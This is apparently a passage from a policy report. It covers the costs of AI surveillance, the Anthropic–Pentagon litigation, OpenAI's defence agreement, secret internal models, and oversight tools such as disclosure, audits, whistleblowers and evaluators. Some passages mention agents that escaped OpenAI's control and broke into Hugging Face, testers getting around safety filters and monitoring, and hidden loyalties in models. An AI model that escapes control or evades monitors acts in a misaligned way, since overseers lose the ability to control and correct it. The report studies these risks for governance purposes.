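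The table uses Anthropic's prices for two models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in October 2025, cost $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. Mythos Preview cost $25 and $125 in 2026. The human figure assumes an analyst who reads 250 words a minute, works 2,000 hours a year and costs $100,000 a year.

| Reader | Yearly cost per person watched | Yearly cost for a million people |
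|---|---|---|
| Human analysts | $9,125 | $9.1 billion, for about 91,000 analysts |
| Mythos Preview | $100 | $100 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $4 | $4 million |

On these assumptions, an agency would need a staff the size of the Stasi's to read the records of one million people. The small model could read the records of all 270 million or so American adults for about $1.1 billion a year. Having Mythos Preview reread the most interesting 1% would add less than $0.3 billion. The United States spends more than $70 billion a year on its national intelligence programme.

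The calculation leaves out the cost of obtaining and storing the records, and the true volume could easily be ten times larger or smaller. It also ignores the model's mistakes. If one adult in 100,000 is planning an attack, and the model flags 90% of these plotters but also 0.1% of everyone else, it would flag about 2,400 plotters and 270,000 innocent people. Investigators would have to tell them apart, so staff numbers still limit an agency that wants to catch terrorists. They limit a government much less if it wants a list of its critics, because it can cancel a contract or refuse a visa without checking each name carefully.

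### Anthropic's two exceptions

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use allowed cyberattacks and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company in autumn 2025 to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

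Anthropic's chief executive defended the exceptions on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. He thought such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. He also considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence.

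Hours before that statement, Zeale reported, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, had argued that mass domestic surveillance was already illegal and that the department would never engage in it. The two men may have meant different things by surveillance, since otherwise Anthropic's exception would not have restricted anything the department intended to do. An official could buy a million people's location records and have a model summarise them without believing that this was illegal mass surveillance.

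On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Three days earlier, Hegseth had threatened either to apply that label or to issue an order under the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security and forced it to supply Claude without limits.

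### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in that case concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about their draft contract, writing that "we are very close here". She concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, and that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

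The other law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld Hegseth's use of it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In that ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that a model trained to refuse certain tasks might fail when the military needed it. He mentioned the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The panel also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI.

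The judges disagreed partly because the laws are worded differently, but they also read the government's motives differently. Lin gave weight to Trump's and Hegseth's public statements, while Katsas gave more weight to the department's stated reasons for doubting the product.

For now, the department may keep Claude out of its systems, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. By 11 September, officials were ready to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the panel's ruling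 exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

### OpenAI's agreement

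OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department of War on the day Trump banned Anthropic. The company said the agreement had the same two limits, plus one on high-stakes automated decisions, and later published extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Listed purposes, with exceptions | "All lawful purposes", with exceptions |
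| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| What the supplier can see | Neither the requests nor how the department uses the model | Enough to verify compliance, according to OpenAI |
| What the supplier can do about a breach | It cannot alter or shut down a delivered model | It can end the contract |

The first published version prohibited only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claims about it misleading at best. On 2 March OpenAI added a clause prohibiting deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased personal data, one of Amodei's main worries. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the service without a new agreement.

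The added clause is an improvement, but "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for argument. Under the 2008 law at issue in *Clapper*, the NSA collects the messages of many Americans who communicate with foreign targets, and the government calls this collection incidental. A department lawyer could also call it incidental when an AI search aimed at foreigners turns up Americans. OpenAI published only extracts, so outsiders can't check whether another clause deals with this. The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect any proof that the limits would hold.

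### Whether a contract can bind use the supplier cannot see

On the evidence before Lin, Anthropic's limits on the department were purely contractual. The company handed over a finished model and could not see what officials asked it. It could learn of a breach only from someone inside, and a cleared employee who reported a classified use to the company might go to prison. Asking how the model had been used was also risky. After an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, Michael's memorandum justifying the designation listed the question as a sign of hostility, although Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

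A model's refusals work without human monitoring because the company trains them into the weights. The D.C. Circuit noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. In one case Lin described, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The case illustrates why refusals are a weak safeguard, since a model can refuse a disease researcher's request yet summarise a file of phone records without any information about whether a judge approved their collection.

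A customer can also ask for a model that refuses less. According to records described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), the military wanted "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. An army has ordinary reasons to want this, because a model that won't discuss explosives is of little use to it. But the fewer requests a model refuses, the closer it comes to an AI staff that is loyal to one leader, which would make a coup easier.

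OpenAI tries to solve the problem by keeping the model in a cloud, where it runs its own automatic checks and has engineers with security clearances. This is better than having no view of how the model is used. But the checks process text without its legal background, so they may not reveal whether a person in a file is American or how an agency got the file. The engineers can object inside the company or the department, but they can't tell the public what they saw.

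Even a supplier that discovers a breach has little power to stop it. OpenAI's stated remedy is to end the contract. June's Memorandum 11, besides its rule against switching off military systems, requires agencies to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. An agency could also run a model with published weights on its own computers, without a supplier. A contract can therefore give honest officials a clear rule to follow and whistleblowers a rule to cite, but it does little to restrain officials who intend to break it in secret.

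The public knows about these terms largely because one supplier, Anthropic, refused them and went to court. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Those vendors' agreements attracted far less attention, and The Intercept had to sue to get the contract records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

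### Who decides what is lawful

The government argues that the president and Congress should make military decisions because Americans elect them and can vote them out, whereas nobody elected Amodei. This argument doesn't depend on the merits of surveillance or autonomous weapons. A different chief executive might use the same power to block a war he disliked or to win better terms from the government. The government's case also rests on a comparison with companies that make missiles, which don't choose the targets. Hegseth said Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

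Michael testified that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits if the department called the company in real time to ask, but commanders could hardly wait for a company's answer during a missile attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

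Anthropic conceded much of this. Amodei wrote that the department makes military decisions and may choose its own contractors, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. The company claimed only the right to refuse to sell for two purposes. Lin agreed that the department could have bought from someone else, as it later did.

The democratic argument is strongest when voters and legislators know what officials think the law allows. Between 2006 and 2013 they did not know, and a programme that officials called lawful turned out to have no basis in the statute. Permission for "all lawful uses" covers whatever government lawyers privately conclude is legal, until a court or Congress corrects them. The White House has forbidden unlawful surveillance with AI, but how strict that rule is depends on how agencies interpret the law.

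Congress is better placed than any supplier to decide whether law enforcement and intelligence agencies may buy personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

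## How outsiders can check a system without its being published

Congress can forbid a use of AI only if its members know about it, and a court can rule on that use only if someone brings a case. Neither step requires a company or agency to release copies of its system. The owner can tell the public that the system exists, show a regulator how staff use it, and let outside experts test it.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

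Daniel Kokotajlo objects to secret AI development mainly because so few people would review it. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that only a few dozen people would be assigned to assess whether a company's most advanced AI is trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to believe. Officials would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak information.

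Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued and concluded that the test was safe. He expects equally serious arguments about AI, but with fewer calculations, because scientists have no laws for predicting what goals a model will acquire in training.

The same few people would also decide how to use the system, including whether it should side with the company or the government in a dispute and whether to record who asks it for what. The military would want help winning the next war, the lawyers would want help with lawsuits, and the security team would want to know which employees might be leaking. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely outcome is an AI that these people wrongly believe to be safe. If it is safe, they will have unprecedented power, and even well-meaning leaders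 may abuse it, for example to avoid a trial for earlier reckless decisions.

He wants chief executives to promise publicly that they will not train such a system in secret. Reporting rules would make the promise hard to break unnoticed. Once a company's models reached a set score, it would publish its best internal results on every important measure. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers heavily monitored access to the models its own staff use. It would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes its systems do not endanger the public. Its employees could criticise that document online without asking permission.

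### Theft, misuse and cost

The proposal for 10,000 outside researchers is the easiest to criticize. Under such a rule, Anthropic might have had to give them Mythos Preview in February 2026, when its own staff began using it widely and almost nobody had fixed the software flaws it could find. If one researcher in 1,000 worked for a criminal gang or a foreign government, about ten criminals or foreign agents would have had the best hacking tool in the world.

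A company could give most researchers a version that refuses to help with hacking, as Anthropic later did for the public with Fable 5. Those researchers would learn less about the unrestricted version that the company's staff use, but a smaller group of vetted researchers could test it.

Researchers who use a model on the company's servers can't copy its weights, but a rival could use their accounts to collect answers for distillation. Limiting each account's queries would slow this down. Kokotajlo thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate the harm from openness. He argues that foreign adversaries will probably know about the system anyway, and that arguments about its safety won't help them build one faster. This is a good argument for publishing the safety case but a weaker one for giving outsiders access, because a spy agency that already knows a model exists still gains from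 being able to use it.

The financial cost is modest. Suppose each researcher sends the model 10 million tokens a month and receives 2 million in reply. At the price of Mythos Preview, that costs $500 a month per researcher, or $60 million a year for 10,000 researchers. Vetting and monitoring them would add to the cost, and the company would have fewer chips for its own research.

The benefit may also be smaller than the 10- to 1,000-fold gain in brainpower that Kokotajlo hopes for. If 30 people inside the company study the models and check the safety case full time, and 10,000 outsiders each spend 5% of their time on the same work, the outsiders add the equivalent of 500 full-time staff, about 17 times the number inside. A 1,000-fold gain would take 30,000 outsiders working full time. But even a few outsiders help if their careers don't depend on the company.

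### Thompson's test

The political theorist Dennis Thompson pointed out in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that voters can't hold officials to account for a policy they don't know about, but that some policies fail if everyone knows the details. He argued that a secret can be legitimate if citizens and their representatives can openly debate whether officials should keep that kind of secret. For example, people can debate whether the police should use unmarked cars without knowing the number plates.

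Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview does fairly well on this test, because the company announced it and critics could dispute its reasons. The secret reading of the Patriot Act fails, because voters did not know there was anything to debate. The White House's unpublished review framework does a little better than the Patriot Act reading, because people at least know it exists and can demand to see it.

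An AI company could meet the test by publishing a rule about its secrets, such as a promise to announce every new model within three months of first using it internally. Rivals would learn little from the rule, and legislators could decide whether three months was too long.

The test has limits. Thompson was writing about governments, and voters can't remove a company's leaders if they dislike its rule on secrecy. Public debate may also mean little if people don't know how often officials keep a certain kind of secret or what harm it has done. And a majority may approve of secret surveillance that falls mainly on a minority.

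### A ladder of disclosure

Each further disclosure a developer makes about a system helps outsiders in a different way. The developer can also disclose more to some audiences than to others. For example, a regulator might see everything except the weights, while the public learns only that the system exists and how well it scores.

| What the developer discloses | Who would learn it | What it could help them stop | What an attacker gains |
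|---|---|---|---|
| That the system exists | Everyone | Use of a system that nobody outside has thought to ask about | Proof that such a system is possible, and a target to steal |
| Capability scores | Everyone, perhaps after a delay | Surprise attacks on unprepared defenders, and an unnoticed speed-up in research | An idea of how far ahead the developer is |
| Internal uses | Regulators in detail, the public in summary | Use against citizens, employees or competitors | Ideas for new uses, and hints about investigations |
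| The safety case | Regulators and outside scientists in full, the public without details of safeguards | Use of a system that is less safe than its developer believes | Weak points in the safeguards, if the details leak |
| Access for outside testers | Testers with different employers | False or mistaken claims in everything above | Answers to train on, and accounts to steal |
| The weights | Everyone | Exclusive access | The whole system, without its safeguards |

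Anthropic took the first two steps on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan published the company's training record. Its charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 机器之心. The newest scores well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. The public learned that these models exist and roughly how capable they are, but not what Anthropic uses them for.

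Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report how internal models score on a few public tests of AI research and software engineering, although the best models may soon be too good for those tests to be informative. They also suggest reporting what share of internal computing goes to these models, because a model often does better when it can compute for longer. Companies would disclose that figure only in confidence, because publishing a sudden increase could push competitors to race.

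Information about internal uses matters most for preventing surveillance and coercion, since even a mediocre model can compile a list of a government's critics. An agency can disclose a lot about its uses without warning its targets. American courts publish yearly statistics on police wiretaps, including the types of crime involved, without naming the suspects. Companies worry that describing their uses would embarrass them, and Charnock and colleagues accept that confidentiality can't eliminate this risk, but the public often most needs to know about the uses that would embarrass a company.

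Charnock and colleagues would keep only the details of safeguards confidential in the safety case, because a company can usually describe the training that shapes a model's behaviour without helping anyone get around it. Other harmless details can also help outsiders judge a company's testing. Anthropic disclosed that it had set aside 24 hours for testing Mythos Preview's behaviour before wide internal use, so outsiders can argue about whether one day was enough. But a duty to publish can lead a company to stop looking for problems it would have to report.

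Outside testers can find problems that a company has missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers got access to unpublished versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety filters and found ways around them, which helped the companies improve the filters. Testers looking for a secret loyalty in a model need to do more than chat with it, and may also need to see its training data.

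Publishing a model's weights would let anyone search it for hidden loyalties, and it would end exclusive access. But the developer could never take the weights back, and the public still would not know how the company uses its own copies. The other five disclosures can reveal more about misuse at much lower risk.

### What the law requires for internal models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on internal deployment. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends compulsory transparency as the starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

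| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | A published safety framework, confidential quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use, and incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | The state gets summaries instead of test results and has no independent way to check them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, but with incident reports within 72 hours and registration every two years | Registration identifies the company but not its internal models |
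| The EU's AI Act and code of practice | Duties in force since August 2025, though signing the code is voluntary | Risk assessment throughout a model's life, and reports of serious incidents | Regulators get the most detailed reports only when a company puts a model on the market |
| The White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December | Minimum standards are not due until 31 January 2027 |

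*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds three weaknesses in the state and European rules. The first is that their scope is unclear. In California and New York, companies must review the risks before they use a frontier model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". European law may apply when a company builds a model into a system for its own use, but nobody has tested this reading.

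Second, the rules are written for models that change little between reviews. A company might assess a model in January and then train it further every day in February, give it new tools and connect it to other models. If the company regards each change as minor, it may report nothing until the next quarterly summary, by which time the model may be far more capable.

The third weakness is that regulators don't know what to ask for. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would let the Energy Department demand a company's code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to find out that the company had a system worth examining. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by stationing inspectors at power plants.

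California's SB 53 did not cover one of the first serious incidents, the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in did not meet the threshold for a report. The law counts a loss of control as reportable only if it causes death or injury. The public has a detailed account of the break-in because OpenAI chose to publish one.

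Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of internal models changes significantly. If companies will disclose only a little, the researchers would start with four things: how internal models differ in ability from public ones, what safeguards apply to them, which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, and how much of the training process human experts review. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* suggests that companies also give regulators the underlying test data, as banks and drug companies already do. It also raises the option of making executives personally liable for knowingly misdescribing their internal systems.

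Outside auditors could check such reports. The White House said on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the government has set minimum standards for the companies' internal controls. De Boer reports in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that California plans to certify independent AI auditors, but its registry doesn't have to be fully running until 2029.

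A stricter proposal, SB 27 (the Keeping Human Control of AI Act), reached the California legislature on 8 December. It would bar the largest developers from using a new model for AI research for a set period after they last changed its weights. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill because it could slow AI development. *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) explains that a company could still test the model, sell it and use it for safety work during that period. Customers and outside testers could therefore have the model before the company used it to help build a successor. But the state would need a way to find out whether a company had started using the model for AI research too early.

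### The problem with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations

SB 53 applies to a model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ basic calculations to train it, including any later training. Legislators chose computing power because a company knows the figure before testing the model, and because they expected the most capable models to need the most computing. The second reason now looks weak. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic co-founder Kaplan wrote in a December post that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that another co-founder clarified that this count includes the training after pretraining.

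SB 53 probably still applies to Anthropic as a company, because it covers any developer that has trained even one model above the threshold. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Mythos and Fable used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. But many of the law's duties concern only models above the threshold, so Anthropic's other models may fall outside them however capable they are. A company whose best model used 9 × 10²⁵ operations would have no duties under the law.

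A fixed threshold also covers less each year. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁶ next year and about 3 × 10²⁵ the year after. The law would stop applying to new models as dangerous as the ones it was written for.

A lower threshold, however, could burden small developers and help their richer rivals. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, made this objection on 30 November to a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ operations. He called it about 100 times lower than the roughly 10²⁷ operations he associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Four days later, Kaplan's post showed that most of that year's Claude models had used at most a tenth of the computing Sacks associated with leading models. Sacks may still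 be right about small developers, but he was arguing about a number that companies had kept secret, and public estimates for Anthropic's models had generally been too high.

To avoid burdening small companies, SB 27 would apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year. But it would also miss a group that stole a model or copied one cheaply by distillation.

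Regulators could measure capability instead, though no single number works well. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) were almost identical on that measure, yet Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. Anthropic would combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much of the company's research is done by AI. Anthropic also wants independent evaluators to see the company's internal processes, which would let them check the numbers it reports.

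### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who can reveal a use that a company has left out of its reports. SB 53 forbids companies from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic risks. The largest developers must also offer them an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates on each investigation.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. An engineer who happened to notice that the chief executive's requests to a model had left no record might not qualify. SB 53 also defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon or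 an AI that escapes control. A chief executive's use of AI to spy on politicians would not meet that definition. California's general whistleblower law would protect an employee who reported a crime, but much of what an executive could do with a secret model may be legal. New York's act has no whistleblower protection.

Whistleblowing is much harder if the government is helping to keep the secret. Kokotajlo thinks even a company leader who wanted to seize power would tell the president about the project. If the president knew nothing, a whistleblower might alarm him into shutting it down. If the company had already persuaded him that secrecy was keeping the technology from China, he would see the whistleblower as a traitor. Officials could also classify the project, and an employee who went to a newspaper would then risk prison.

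A whistleblower can succeed even when an official withholds the complaint from Congress. In 2019 an intelligence officer reported that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies found the complaint credible, which gave the acting director of national intelligence seven days by law to send it to Congress. After consulting the Justice Department, the acting director withheld it. The inspector general then told a House committee that the complaint existed, without revealing what it said, and Congress had the full text within three weeks. Knowing that the complaint existed was enough for the committee to pursue it, but the committee learned this from an official whom the president could fire, and Trump fired him in April 2020.

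### Cleared legislators and courts

Legislators with security clearances can review a system without revealing it to rivals, but they may lack the expertise to judge what they hear. In 2003 the White House briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller on secret NSA surveillance and forbade him to discuss it with his staff. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that, as neither a technician nor a lawyer, he could not evaluate the programme without advice. A legislator who is told that an AI model passed its safety tests has the same problem, so oversight committees need cleared technical staff and the right to question outside testers in private.

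Unlike ordinary whistleblowers, members of Congress have constitutional protection for what they say in official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Supreme Court later held that prosecutors could not charge him for it. Few members have followed him, partly because their colleagues can remove them from committees or expel them.

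A court can order officials to stop, which a single legislator can't do, but it depends on what the government tells it. In 2011 Judge John Bates of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court complained that the government had admitted, for the third time in less than three years, to substantially misrepresenting the scope of a major collection programme. In cases about AI, the court could appoint an independent expert to run the model and read its records, so that it wouldn't have to rely on the agency's description.

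If the executive branch and the company agree to conceal a system, legislators and judges may hear the same false account from both. Normally a company can contradict officials, as Anthropic did in its lawsuit over military use. But a company that wants to keep the secret has no reason to sue, and if officials never apply for a court order, no judge will hear of the system. Legislators can still subpoena records and cut off public funding, but a company with its own revenue may not need it.

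### Access for several independent bodies

Giving several bodies access makes concealment harder, because a company or president would have to deceive or silence all of them. Some companies have started doing this voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models in 2026, for the first assessment of internal risks across companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company. The evaluators would have about as much access as the company's own risk assessment teams, and would verify safety practices and report incidents.

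Several evaluators are better than one only if they work separately. Suppose each has a 60% chance of missing a hidden misuse. Three evaluators who investigate independently would all miss it about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216). If all three read the same company report, which leaves the misuse out, the second and third add nothing. Evaluators should therefore each choose for themselves which records to inspect and which employees to interview.

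Evaluators also need protection from the company they inspect. Anthropic invited its evaluators and can presumably ask them to leave, and it has already limited how much of METR's evidence the public may see. A law could give access to bodies that answer to different people, such as a regulator, an auditor working for Congress and a non-profit research group. None would need to take the weights away, and confidentiality agreements could protect trade secrets as long as they left evaluators free to report crimes.

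A president and a company acting together could still shut out most outside evaluators. The company could cancel its voluntary arrangements with them, and the president could classify the system so that uncleared evaluators had to leave. An export order like the one in June could exclude foreign testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, overnight. One partial defence is to require every evaluator to state publicly each quarter whether it had full access. If three stopped publishing in the same month, journalists and legislators would know to ask why.

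The company could also let the evaluators stay but hide a model from them and run it in secret. To catch this, the evaluators could compare the company's chips and electricity use with the work it has declared. If the declared models accounted for only 80% of the computing, the evaluators could ask what the other 20% was used for. Anthropic already wants evaluators to monitor how it divides its computing power.
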